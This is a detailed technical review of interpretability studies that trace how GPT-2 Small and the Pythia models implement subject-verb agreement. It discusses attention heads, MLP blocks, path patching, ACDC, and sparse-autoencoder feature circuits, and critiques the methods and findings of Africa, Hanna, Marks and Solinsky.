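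Swapping only the attention weights is a poor test for agreement, because a head can carry the subject's number in its values. Suppose a head at the last word puts a weight of 0.70 on "key" and 0.68 on "keys", and reads a value of +1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural one. It contributes a strong signal, +0.70 on the singular prompt and −0.68 on the plural prompt. If only the weights from the plural run are moved into the singular run, the contribution changes from +0.70 to +0.68, and the head seems to have no effect. The more reliably a head finds the subject regardless of its number, the less of its effect this test will detect.

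The procedure suited the task for which Vig and colleagues designed it. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the model has to resolve the pronoun. Changing "she" to "he" changes which noun a head should attend to, and this difference appears in the attention weights. Vig and colleagues found clear effects on this task, and ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads were enough to match the effect of all of them.

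Finlayson and colleagues also tried setting heads to zero, which removes everything a head contributes, including its values. This gave more consistent results. Head 10 of layer 0 always had a strong effect, and it always attends to the second word of the prompt. They took this as a sign that attention in the lower layers depends on word position rather than structure. But in most of their templates, the second word is the subject. A head that always attends to that word would pick up the subject's number with the same attention weights every time, so replacing the weights would never reveal its effect. The templates can't show whether such a head would still attend to the subject if it were elsewhere in the sentence.

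Zeroing also had small but consistently positive effects across many heads in the top layers, except in sentences with adverbs. Because zeroing a head removes everything it does, these effects don't show that the heads carry grammatical number. Later experiments replaced a head's whole output, and Yao and colleagues traced most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1B to a single head.

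## Attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2

Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent effects from attention heads in GPT-2 Small, probably because they replaced only the attention weights. Later studies replaced the whole output of a head or an MLP block, and searched for a set of components sufficient for agreement. In the preprint *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, David Africa (2025) found that 12 of the model's 144 heads nearly match its full performance on the simplest prompts. This is limited evidence about agreement, mainly because the search ignored the MLP blocks, at least one of which is essential.

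### Patching one connection at a time

Ordinary patching overwrites a component's output for every later part of the model. *Path patching* overwrites it for one receiver and leaves the others alone. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so the experimenter can change a single term. To test a circuit, one sets the input of each component v to

input(v) = sum over earlier components u of [ z(u) if the circuit keeps the connection from u to v, otherwise z′(u) ]

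where z(u) is the output of u in the current run and z′(u) is its output on a prompt whose subject has the other number.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 Small. The number is so large because each head has three inputs, two that set its attention weights and one that supplies the values it copies. An automated search called ACDC goes through the connections and removes those that can be replaced with hardly any change in the output. This is slow, so researchers often estimate each connection's effect from the slope of the score, as in attribution patching.

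This shortcut failed badly for agreement. Hanna and colleagues tried it on 2,000 sentences with varied structures, and the circuits it found were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. One method that worked averages the slope at several points between the two prompts, which helps when the score is flat around the original prompt but changes further along. All the methods that worked gave a high score to the connection from the word embeddings to MLP block 0, so at least one MLP block belongs in any faithful agreement circuit for GPT-2 Small.

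### Twelve heads for the simplest prompts

In Africa's prompts, the subject is a name ("Alice") or two names joined by "and" ("Alice and Bob"), and the model must predict the right verb form, such as "walks" or "walk". The score is the logit of the correct form minus that of the incorrect one. Other prompts use a pronoun, a negation, some context before the subject, the past tense or an irregular verb. For each setting, a greedy search adds heads to the circuit one at a time, with the activations of heads outside the circuit replaced by activations from other prompts. Africa had 80 hours for the project and chose a greedy search because it takes little compute. The search can miss heads that help only in combination, for example when one uses another's output.

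Head 11.6 is head 6 of layer 11. The circuit for the simplest setting consists of heads 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 2.1, 2.6, 6.0, 9.4, 10.0, 11.4, 11.6 and 11.7. Half of these twelve heads are in the first three layers, although Africa concludes that GPT-2 relies on a small set of heads, particularly in later layers.

Twelve heads are 8% of GPT-2 Small's attention heads but a smaller share of the network, because the MLP blocks hold about two thirds of the weights in its layers. The search left the MLP blocks out, so they presumably kept running as usual. On a prompt like "Alice", they may have produced most of the agreement, since a head has no earlier word from which to bring the subject's number. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a circuit in Pythia-70M that handles agreement between adjacent subjects and verbs without attention.

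The behaviour that the circuit reproduces is also weak. Africa reports an accuracy of only 63%, apparently for the full model, when a single name is followed by a regular present-tense verb, where guessing would get 50%. The average logit difference is 0.46, which makes the right form about 1.6 times as probable as the wrong one, and it varies a lot between prompts (standard deviation 1.73).

Plural subjects have their own setting, so the simplest setting seems to contain only singular subjects. If so, a set of heads that always favours "walks" would get every prompt in that setting right. Scoring by minimal pairs would have prevented this.

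### The same heads for every setting

Africa's circuits grow quickly when the prompts change:

| Setting | Heads in the circuit | Share of the 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 12 | 8% |
| Pronoun as subject | 22 | 15% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 16% |
| Negation | 29 | 20% |
| Past tense | 55 | 38% |
| Context before the subject | 82 | 57% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 67% |
| Several changes combined | 125 | 87% |

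Africa interprets the growth as evidence that GPT-2 spreads more complex processing over more heads. But circuit size doesn't consistently increase with how hard the sentences are for the model. On singular names with regular verbs, accuracy is 90% with a negation and 62% in the past tense, yet the past-tense circuit has almost twice as many heads. The past tense also has little to do with agreement, because "walked" is the same after "Alice" and after "Alice and Bob".

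All eight lists begin with the same twelve heads in the same order, so the searches evidently started from the simplest circuit. These heads would then recur in every setting whatever their function, so their recurrence is not a good reason to think, as Africa suggests, that some of them handle the core of verb agreement. Performance drops drastically without heads 0.4, 0.8, 11.4, 11.6 and 11.7, which is better evidence that they matter, although a head in layer 0 could be important for nearly any prediction.

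The added heads are more informative because the circuits are almost perfectly nested. Every head in the plural circuit is also in the negation circuit, every head in the negation circuit is in the past-tense circuit, and all of those are in the circuit for prompts with added context. Only one of these 82 heads is missing from the irregular-verb circuit, and only two of that circuit's 97 heads are missing from the combined circuit. The past-tense circuit contains all 17 of the heads added for negation, but would contain only five or six if the searches had picked their additions at random.

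There is no sign of heads that specialise in negation or plural subjects. Each search seems to have followed much the same ranking of heads but stopped at a different point. Nine heads (0.6, 0.10, 1.8, 4.4, 9.6, 10.7, 11.1, 11.3 and 11.11) are added to the circuit in every setting beyond the simplest and would be natural to study next.

Africa also suggests that the irregular-verb and combined circuits use similar mechanisms because they share 95 heads, but two random sets of the same sizes would share about 84. The combined circuit's good performance surprised Africa, but it also needs no special explanation if the circuit kept 125 of the 144 heads.

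### Reading a head's job from its attention

Africa sorted the twelve original heads by where they attend in four short sentences, such as "Alice walks" and "Alice and Bob walk". Heads 0.8 and 1.0 spread their attention over all the earlier words. Head 1.1 attends to "and", which would help the model recognise a plural subject. Heads 0.4 and 6.0 attend mainly to their own position or spread their attention evenly, whether the subject is singular or plural. Most of the rest presumably belong to a group that attends strongly from the verb to the subject.

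These labels are guesses, as Africa acknowledges. The subject is usually the first word, and many heads in the later layers attend to the first word whatever it is. GPT-2 also predicts the verb at the word before it, so the attention from "walks" back to "Alice" comes too late to influence that prediction and can affect only what follows the verb.

Attention to the subject may matter little. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads of GPT-2 Small (2.9, 3.6, 4.3 and 6.0) that earlier work had found to attend from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 unfinished sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with a word that suits the flower ("blooming") or the bed ("made"). They scored the model from 0 (it treats the bed as the subject) to 1 (it treats the flower as the subject). GPT-2 Small averaged 0.94, and still averaged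 0.72 when they forced all four heads to attend only to the bed. The four heads did not have a significantly larger effect on this score than random sets of four, but they did on a measure that used the whole distribution over next words.

Only head 6.0 is among Africa's twelve, and Africa classed it with the heads that do not track the subject. Head 2.9 is not in the circuit of 125. Timkey and Linzen tested the meaning of the next word, not the form of the verb, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But they do show that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to what the model uses the head for.

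### A route through Pythia-160M

Hanna's 2023 conference poster, *Learning to Agree*, shows more clearly how information about grammatical number could move through a model, although in Pythia-160M rather than GPT-2. Hanna ran ACDC separately on sentences with each type of difficult construction and tested MLP blocks as well as attention heads. The score was the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the total for those that don't.

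The poster's example is "The customers the chef likes", which needs a plural verb such as "come" even though the nearest noun and the nearest verb are both singular. The circuit contains attention heads 2.6 and 6.4 and MLP blocks 0, 4, 8, 9 and 10. Head 6.4 passes the subject's number to MLP blocks 8, 9 and 10 and directly to the output.

Hanna checked what this head writes using the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate vector into word scores as if it were the final residual stream. In the example, the head's output favours "are" and "were", but also "sont" and "hebben", plural verbs in French and Dutch. This is good evidence that the output carries number, because a head that had only learned that "come" often follows "customers" would not be expected to favour French and Dutch plurals.

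Africa's circuit and Hanna's are similar only in outline. Both have components in layer 0 and in the last third of the model, with a few heads in between. The head numbers can't be compared because the two models were trained separately, so head 6.4 in one need not correspond to head 6.4 in the other. Africa's search can't confirm the MLP half of the route, but other work on GPT-2 Small gives it some support. Hanna and colleagues found that block 0 is essential for agreement there too. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied another task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They found that heads bring in information from earlier words and that MLP blocks 8 to 11 are among the main contributors to the output. Agreement in GPT-2 could plausibly follow the same plan.

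### How much a whole block can show

In Hanna's circuit, the grammatical number of "customers" reaches the end of the sentence largely through one attention head, and later MLP blocks respond to it. The circuit doesn't show how much of each block is involved. An MLP block in Pythia-160M or GPT-2 Small has 3,072 activations at every position, and a search that replaces them all at once will include the block whether agreement depends on three of them or three thousand.

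Results from other models suggest that agreement can depend on a handful of units. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that a small set of neurons in the last MLP blocks reads the number signal from one head, and Yao and colleagues identified single activations in Pythia-1B. Heads can also be divided into smaller parts. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) looks for agreement in a subset of the weights of GPT-2 Small's layer 6 attention.

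MLP block 0 of Pythia-160M receives only the embedding of the current word, because Pythia's heads and MLP blocks run in parallel. Its presence in the circuit means that the model needs more information about "customers" than the embedding provides in usable form. That information could be the word's number or the fact that it is a noun.

Keeping whole components also makes a circuit look better than it is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC on five Pythia models, mostly for a copying task. They scored each circuit twice, once with only the connections ACDC had selected and once with every outgoing connection of the components involved. Including every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can even do fairly well at a task it wasn't selected for. Hanna and colleagues' large circuit for completing phrases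 like "diamonds, and other" with "gems" was moderately faithful on agreement.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches under the same conditions and found different circuits that worked equally well. In a smaller experiment on agreement, circuits found with rare and common words also differed, but the connections that most of them shared recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Hanna's poster is labelled as work in progress and shows one circuit, so it is unclear which of its parts would appear again in a second search. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that the choice of contrasting prompts also matters. "Alice" and "Alice and Bob" differ in length and in the number of names as well as in grammatical number, so a search that swaps activations between them could pick up heads that respond to any of these.

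Neither Africa nor Hanna reports testing a finished circuit on a sentence type that wasn't used to find it. Africa searched again in each setting, and Hanna ran ACDC separately on each construction. Africa's settings also have no prepositional phrases or relative clauses between subject and verb, so the model never has to pick between two nouns of different number. A natural next experiment would be to search for a circuit, with the MLP blocks included, on sentences with subjects like "the key to the cabinets", and then test it on sentences with relative clauses.

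## Sparse features in Pythia-70M: agreement across a relative clause

In Hanna's circuit for Pythia-160M, each MLP block is a single part, with thousands of activations at every position. In a 2024 preprint, published in revised form in 2025, Marks and colleagues searched the smaller Pythia-70M for much finer parts. These are directions in activation space that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. They report that about 100 of them account for most of the model's agreement behaviour, and they trace how the number of "girls" reaches the verb in "The girls that the teacher sees have". Their account is easy to follow, but the circuit it describes reproduces only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb, and the search method misses some of the steps that make these sentences hard.

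### Splitting an activation into features

A single output coordinate usually responds to a jumble of unrelated things, so knowing that it matters for agreement explains little. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to find directions that are easier to interpret. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction of length 1, called a *feature*, and f(x) is that feature's activation, which is either zero or positive. The vector b is a constant. The last term, ε(x), is the *error*: whatever part of x the features fail to capture. Training minimises

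(length of ε) + 0.1 × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features.

Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders for Pythia-70M. One covers the word embeddings, and the others cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of the six layers. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, or 64 for each dimension of the vector it reconstructs. On average, a token activates between 54 and 108 features in the residual stream and between 127 and 215 in the attention outputs.

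According to the preprint, the errors account for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, although its tables give 17% for the attention output of layer 4. Variance is a poor guide to how much the errors matter. The autoencoder for the MLP output of layer 2 captures the most variance, 99%, but replacing the original output with its reconstruction does the most relative damage to the model's predictions. In the residual stream after layer 2, the features capture 96% of the variance. Removing the other 4% raises the model's average loss by 0.55, so the geometric mean of the probability it gives to the actual next token falls to about 58% of its former value.

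Marks and colleagues therefore keep the errors. The features, the constant and the error add up to exactly the original activation, so writing the activation as this sum doesn't change the model's computation, but it lets an experimenter change one term at a time. A *node* in their circuits is one feature or one error at one token position. They patch an error node as a whole vector of 512 numbers, so it is a far bigger unit than a feature.

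### Which nodes matter: "teacher" and "teachers"

To find the important nodes, they compare minimal pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the score

m = log p(are) − log p(is)

Suppose m is −2 on "The teacher" and +2 on "The teachers". We patch nodes from the plural prompt into the singular one, and estimate the indirect effect of each by attribution patching (change in value times slope). With invented numbers, the nodes of one residual stream vector might look like this:

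| Node | Value on "teacher" | Value on "teachers" | Slope of m | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural-noun feature | 0 | 4 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Singular-noun feature | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| School-related feature | 2 | 2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Error | 512 numbers | 512 numbers | 512 slopes | +0.5 |

The error's effect is the sum of its 512 changes, each multiplied by its own slope. The four effects sum to 4, the full difference in score between the two prompts, because the score in this example is linear. The school-related feature has no effect because its value is the same on both prompts, even though the score depends on it.

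The circuit then consists of every node whose average effect over many pairs has an absolute value above a threshold, so it also includes features that push the model towards the wrong verb. With a threshold of 0.1, all but the school-related feature would stay.

Attribution patching uses only the slope at the original prompt, so its estimates can be misleading. Suppose later layers don't respond to the plural-noun feature until its activation passes 1, and m rises by 0.5 for every unit after that. Raising the activation from 0 to 4 then increases m by 1.5, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 0 is zero.

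*Integrated gradients* averages the slope over several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use ten, which in this example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4. The slope is zero at the first two points and 0.5 at the other eight, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, close to the true 1.5. This method takes more computation. Changing an early node also changes the nodes that depend on it, so they have to treat successive parts of the model separately. They checked both methods against exact patching on 30 inputs with a relative clause, and integrated gradients was clearly more accurate in the early layers.

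They estimate the weights of connections between nodes similarly. If the plural-noun feature rises by 4, each unit of that rise directly adds 0.3 to a later verb feature, and each unit of the verb feature adds 0.8 to the score, the connection's weight is 4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.96. "Directly" means that the nodes in between keep their original values. They use a second threshold, about a tenth of the first, to choose which connections to keep. When they evaluate a circuit, they ablate only nodes, so these estimates are the only evidence for the arrows in their diagrams.

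### A hundred features or 1,500 neurons

Marks and colleagues searched for agreement circuits using four kinds of sentence: simple sentences, and sentences with agreement within a relative clause, across a relative clause or across a prepositional phrase. They then measured faithfulness on new minimal pairs, with separate averages for each token position.

The new pairs contain words that were not in the search data. This causes a problem in the early layers, where nodes tend to respond to particular words. A circuit found with "girl" may lack a feature that the model needs for "farmer". Faithfulness is therefore measured only from layer 2 on, with the first two of the six layers left intact. This is reasonable, but it means that the scores don't test how the model recognises a plural noun in those layers, since every circuit gets that information from them.

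Averaged over the four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes are enough to recover most of the model's performance, while it takes about 1,500 neurons to recover half. The gap is wider in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, with 500 nodes against 50,000 neurons. *RelP* (2025) reports the same figures of about 100 and 1,500 for Pythia-70M using relevance patching, a different way of estimating effects. Because it reuses the same autoencoders and task, this confirms that the result doesn't depend on integrated gradients, but not that it would hold with other autoencoders or sentences.

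Error nodes make the gap look larger than it is. A circuit with 90 features and ten error nodes keeps 5,210 numbers, not 100. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison is unfair and repeated it without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Some of the small circuits' performance therefore depends on error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

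The count of 1,500 neurons doesn't mean that agreement has 1,500 separate parts. These neurons are output coordinates, and a feature is usually spread over many of them. The test also ablates the residual stream after every layer, so a circuit that left it out after layer 3, say, would lose everything that earlier layers had passed on. A circuit must therefore include the same signal again in each layer, which might take one feature each time but hundreds of coordinates. Keeping the whole residual stream at just the last word from layer 2 to layer 5 takes 4 × 512 = 2,048 coordinates, so one would expect a count of about 1,500 if the signal were spread over most of them. Arora and colleagues later challenged this baseline, arguing that circuits of neurons can be sparse as well.

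The smallest possible circuit may also have fewer than 100 nodes, because with a threshold, nodes are selected by their individual effects, not by how well they work together. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* criticises this method and reports that learning which features to switch on or off gives smaller circuits that explain more, including for agreement.

The completeness results are more striking. Ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit removes the model's ability to choose the right verb, even when all the errors stay in place, whereas the same effect requires ablating hundreds of neurons. The errors therefore can't support agreement on their own, which is good evidence that the features carry the number signal. It is weaker evidence about the route the signal takes, because the verb preference always has to pass through the residual stream at the last word.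 If a few features there encode the verb form, ablating them will break agreement whichever mechanism produced it. Setting each of the 512 coordinates of that one vector to its average would have the same result, so it is not surprising that the effect takes hundreds of neurons.

### How easy the features are to interpret

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The raters saw the tokens and passages that activate a feature most strongly, and the tokens whose probability changes most when the feature is removed.

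| | Chosen at random | The 30 with the largest effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 |

The features are clearly easier to interpret than the neurons, though 62 out of 100 still leaves a good deal of doubt. The raters, whom the paper calls crowdworkers, came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. A random sample of people would probably have disagreed more, as Marks and colleagues say.

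The ratings measure how sure people are that they understand a feature, but they can be wrong even when they are sure. Raters often described a feature by its topic ("text about politics") and overlooked its grammar ("plural nouns"), a mistake that matters especially for agreement. This may have lowered the scores of some grammatical features or given others a high score for the wrong reason. The researchers, not the raters, wrote the labels in the circuit diagrams, so this mistake doesn't necessarily affect them, but those labels also depend on one group's judgement.

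### From "girls" to "have"

Marks and colleagues most closely examine the circuit for prompts like "The girls that the teacher sees", where the next word should be "have". At "girls", features in the embeddings, the MLP outputs and the residual stream detect that the noun is plural. At "that", other features detect the start of a relative clause. At "sees", the last word of the prompt, attention brings in the subject's number, and features in the later layers, which Marks and colleagues call *verb form discriminators*, raise the probability of "have" relative to "has". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) examines number features in the same model in more detail.

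They divide this process into two pathways. In one, features detect the subject's number and then promote matching verb forms in general. The other also starts by detecting the subject's number, but then uses features that detect phrase and clause boundaries to move this information to the end of the relative clause.

Both pathways must carry grammatical number across the relative clause, because the model predicts the verb at "sees" and a feature at "girls" can influence that prediction only through attention. The pathways differ in whether the boundary detectors help.

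A feature that responds only to the start of the relative clause has the same activation after "girl" and "girls", so patching between the two can't detect it and it could never pass the threshold. Every boundary detector in the circuit must therefore also respond to the subject's number. For example, its activation at "that" might be 5 after "girls" and 4 after "girl". "Relative clause detector" is then an incomplete description, since the feature may also help carry information about the subject's number to the verb.

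The method also assigns an effect of zero to any feature that registers only the number of the attractor, "teacher", because that word is singular in both prompts. The circuit shows how the number of "girls" reaches the verb, but not how the model avoids using the number of "teacher" or "sees" instead, which is the difficult part of these sentences.

The faithfulness test doesn't make up for this. It sets features outside the circuit to their average over the dataset, including any that encode the attractor's number. If the dataset contains both singular and plural attractors, that average lies between the singular and plural values, and the task is easier for the circuit than for the full model. A circuit could then score well without any mechanism for resisting an attractor.

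Gemma-2-2B gives a better idea of how a model could do this. Its circuit has the same kinds of features as Pythia's, plus what Marks and colleagues call *noun phrase number trackers*. The tracker they give as an example is active throughout a noun phrase with a plural head, such as "the girls that the teacher sees", except on a singular phrase inside it. This resembles the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM. Marks and colleagues report no trackers in Pythia-70M, which may not have any, or their effects may have been too small to pass the threshold.

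### Overlap with other sentence types

The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") share over 85% of their features. Some of this overlap is inevitable because Pythia's activations at "The girls" are the same whether "that" or "near" follows.

The overlap after the subject is more informative. Many of the features that detect relative clauses also detect prepositions, which suggests that the model treats both as the start of something that separates a subject from its verb. A simpler explanation could be that some of these features only detect that the previous word was a plural noun. In these templates, "that" and "near" both come immediately after the subject, and the detectors must respond to the subject's number in any case. Sentences with an adverb after the subject ("The girls openly") would help distinguish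 the two explanations, but Marks and colleagues left adverbs out.

Marks and colleagues found less overlap with the circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause, but they give no percentage. They present this as support for Finlayson and colleagues, who had seen a similar pattern in neurons. One reason to expect less overlap is that neither kind of sentence needs features that carry the number to a later word. Another is that Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 for these two circuits in Pythia and 0.1 for the other two, and the higher threshold leaves out nodes with weaker effects.

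The similarities between the circuits seem more important. Many of the features that detect a noun's number or promote a verb form across a relative clause do the same in simple sentences. At least in Pythia-70M, this overlap fits a single mechanism with an extra step for longer distances better than the two mechanisms Finlayson and colleagues suggested for GPT-2.

### What a fifth of the behaviour can show

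The circuit for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Suppose the full model has a score of 3 in favour of the right verb form, which makes that form 20 times as probable as the wrong one, and the fully ablated model has no preference. The circuit would then have a score of 0.63, which makes the right form less than twice as probable as the wrong one. By comparison, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small reached 87% of the full model's score.

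This result also fits poorly with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour, because the circuit that Marks and colleagues describe in detail doesn't explain most of it. They don't comment on the difference. The claim is about an average over four kinds of sentence, and this kind may be harder than the rest. The two counts may also cover different nodes, because the 86 nodes include some from the embeddings and early layers, which the faithfulness test leaves out.

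Marks and colleagues chose a small circuit because labelling features takes time, and they raised the threshold until the number of nodes was manageable. They also chose thresholds by hand so that each diagram would still show the full range of feature types. The diagrams are helpful illustrations, but they don't show that the same few types would account for the nodes below the threshold. Some of the 86 nodes are errors whose content can't be read, so even the fifth that the circuit reproduces is not entirely interpretable. They label these error nodes by their position or by the features around them.

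The other four fifths might come from weaker features of the same types. Agreement would then work much as Marks and colleagues describe, only with more nodes, and the low score would be a minor flaw. If they come from features that do something else, the two pathways would be a small part of how the model handles agreement. Ablating the circuit doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, since both could involve the same few features at the last word. Lowering the threshold step by step and labelling the new nodes would be a direct but slow test.

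The experiments support a narrower claim. Pythia-70M has features that respond to the number of a noun, and others that favour a singular or plural verb. Changing these features changes the model's choice of verb, and from layer 2 on, the circuit has some effect even with words that weren't used to find it. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the beginning and end of the process, but much weaker for the middle, where the boundary detectors are supposed to help carry the number across the clause.

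Marks and colleagues tested their labels more directly on a different task. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. They then examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession, such as those that respond to women's names. On biographies balanced for gender, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The labels were thus good enough to predict the effect of removing the features. The boundary detectors have not been tested this way. If their labels are right, removing them should damage agreement in "The girls that the teacher sees have" but not in "The girls have".

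## Singular and plural features in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues had only weak evidence for how a subject's number reaches the verb in Pythia-70M. In their 2026 preprint *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Jacob Solinsky and Serguei Pakhomov trace individual features through the same model to see at which words they matter. They find that the number reaches the verb both directly and through the word right after the subject, and they attribute some of the model's agreement errors to the indirect route. They also argue that the model marks only plural nouns and treats the singular as a default. That claim is probably right in some form, but its strongest support comes from other studies.

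### New autoencoders and longer sentences

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained their own *TopK* sparse autoencoders on the attention output and the MLP output of each layer. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the largest feature activations (here 32) and sets the rest to zero. They left out the residual stream because it mixes the outputs of all earlier layers. Without it, a circuit also doesn't have to include the same signal again after every layer.

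They also trained autoencoders on the *embedding* matrix (which turns words into vectors), the *unembedding* matrix (which turns the final vector into word scores), and parts of single attention heads. The preprint gives the main autoencoders 32,768 features in one place and 16,384 in another, so it is unclear how finely these autoencoders divide the activations.

A feature's name gives its location. For example, 4:attn:429 is feature 429 of the attention output in layer 4. The six layers are numbered from 0 to 5, so 0:mlp:134 belongs to the first MLP block. The prefixes "we" and "wu" stand for the embedding and unembedding matrices.

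The features account for 80 to 90% of the variance in nearly all the activations. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained autoencoders on an untrained Pythia-70M, and these captured about as much of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful, and that evidence has to come from interventions.

The test sentences include three sets from Marks and colleagues, with agreement across a relative clause, across a prepositional phrase and within a relative clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov added 200 pairs of 11-token prompts, which they wrote with the help of ChatGPT and edited by hand. These prompts have longer relative clauses, as in "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for".

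### A score over 367 verbs

Marks and colleagues compared one pair of verb forms at a time, such as "is" and "are". Solinsky and Pakhomov think this is misleading because "is" and "are" also introduce the progressive ("is sleeping") and "has" and "have" the perfect ("has slept"), so a feature that changes their probabilities may have more to do with tense or aspect than with number. A feature that shifts hundreds of unrelated verbs in the same direction is a much better candidate for a number feature.

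They therefore used 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token. They left out verbs whose forms are often nouns, such as "houses", because a single predicted token doesn't show which of the two the model is about to produce. The score adds up the preferences for all the verbs:

B = sum over verbs v of ln[p(singular form) / p(plural form)] × w(v) × penalties

with the weight

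w(v) = −1 / ln[p(singular form) + p(plural form)]

The logarithm in the first factor keeps "is", "has" and "does" from dominating the total. The weight reduces the influence of verbs that the model is unlikely to produce, since its preferences between their singular and plural forms are mostly noise. After "The dogs that the cat sees", for instance, Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a slightly higher probability than "shoot" (0.00007 against 0.00005). The weighting is mild, since a thousandfold difference in probability changes the weight by a factor of four. A verb whose two forms have a combined probability of 10% gets a weight of 0.43, and one with 0.01% gets 0.11.

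The penalties are meant for patches that change which verbs the model predicts, or whether it predicts a verb. But as printed, they multiply the score, which pulls it towards zero and can be mistaken for a change in number. Suppose B is +2 on singular prompts and −2 on plural ones, and a patch disturbs the choice of verb without affecting number. If the penalties cut the score on a singular prompt from +2 to +1, the patch will seem to have moved the model a quarter of the way towards the plural. This matters little for features with large effects, but it could push a feature with a small effect over the cutoff of 0.2 that Solinsky and Pakhomov use.

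### Choosing the features

Patching every feature at every word would take too long, so they first looked for features whose activations differ between singular and plural prompts. Their measure is *Cliff's delta*. One compares every plural prompt with every singular prompt and computes

(share of comparisons in which the plural value is higher) − (share in which it is lower)

A delta of 1 means that every plural value is above every singular one, and 0 means that neither group tends to be higher. They required a delta of at least 0.7 in either direction. Without ties, a delta of 0.7 means that 85% of comparisons go one way and 15% the other. They also discarded features ranked as unimportant by a gradient estimate.

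They then patched the remaining features and computed the fraction that Yao and colleagues call sufficiency, using B as the score. They computed one fraction for giving a feature its singular value on a plural prompt and another for the reverse. They kept a feature in the circuit if either fraction was above 0.2.

For connections between features, Solinsky and Pakhomov replaced B with the activation of the later feature. This improves on the circuit diagrams of Marks and colleagues, whose arrows are based only on gradient estimates. But in the preprint they report the effects of single features and connections, not the faithfulness or completeness of a whole circuit, so we can't tell how much of the model's agreement their diagrams explain. Some features affected the verb but had no strong connection to any other feature in the circuit, which suggests that parts of the circuit are missing.

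### Number travels in zero, one or two hops

The circuits begin the same way for all sentence types. Several features of the embedding matrix have high values for plural nouns. From the word alone, these features activate plural features in the first MLP block, such as 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829.

The plural features of the embedding matrix are partly specialised by the meaning of the noun. The words that most strongly activate we:108 refer to people and organisations ("teachers", "citizens"), while those for we:1173 are mainly objects ("lamps", "pipes") and those for we:365 relate to art, learning and religion ("poems", "monks"). This specialisation is not strict, since changing we:1173 affects the verb about as much as changing we:108, even though the templates mostly have people as subjects.

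The next step depends on how far the verb is from its subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov use the term *hop* for each transfer by attention from one word to another.

| Route | Example | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 0-hop | The man that the **dogs** | "dogs" is the last word, so its number is already in place |
| 1-hop | The **dogs** that the woman sees | from "dogs" to "sees" |
| 2-hop | The **dogs** that the woman sees | from "dogs" to "that", then to "sees" |

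In the 1-hop route, attention in the last layer carries the signal from 0:mlp:134 at "dogs" to 5:attn:966 at "sees". Lowering 0:mlp:134 to its value on singular subjects moved 5:attn:966 on average 75% of the way to the value it has after a singular subject. A single attention head accounts for 56% of this connection.

The 2-hop route depends on two features at the word after the subject. One, 2:attn:1119, is high after singular nouns and suppresses 4:attn:429, a feature at the last word that promotes plural verbs. The other, 2:attn:4007, is high after plural nouns and activates 4:attn:429. A plural subject therefore promotes plural verbs partly by lowering 2:attn:1119, which would otherwise suppress 4:attn:429.

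Both routes end at features of the unembedding matrix. The more important one is wu:3016, which raises the scores of singular verbs ("delivers", "learns", "includes") and is active unless a plural subject suppresses it. Another feature, wu:2871, promotes plural verbs, but this matters less in these circuits than suppressing the singular. The words that wu:2871 favours include "sont", "são" and "hanno", from French, Portuguese and Italian. Hanna had also seen foreign plural verbs in the output of a head in Pythia-160M, so the two models may represent "plural verb" in a similar way that isn't tied to English words.

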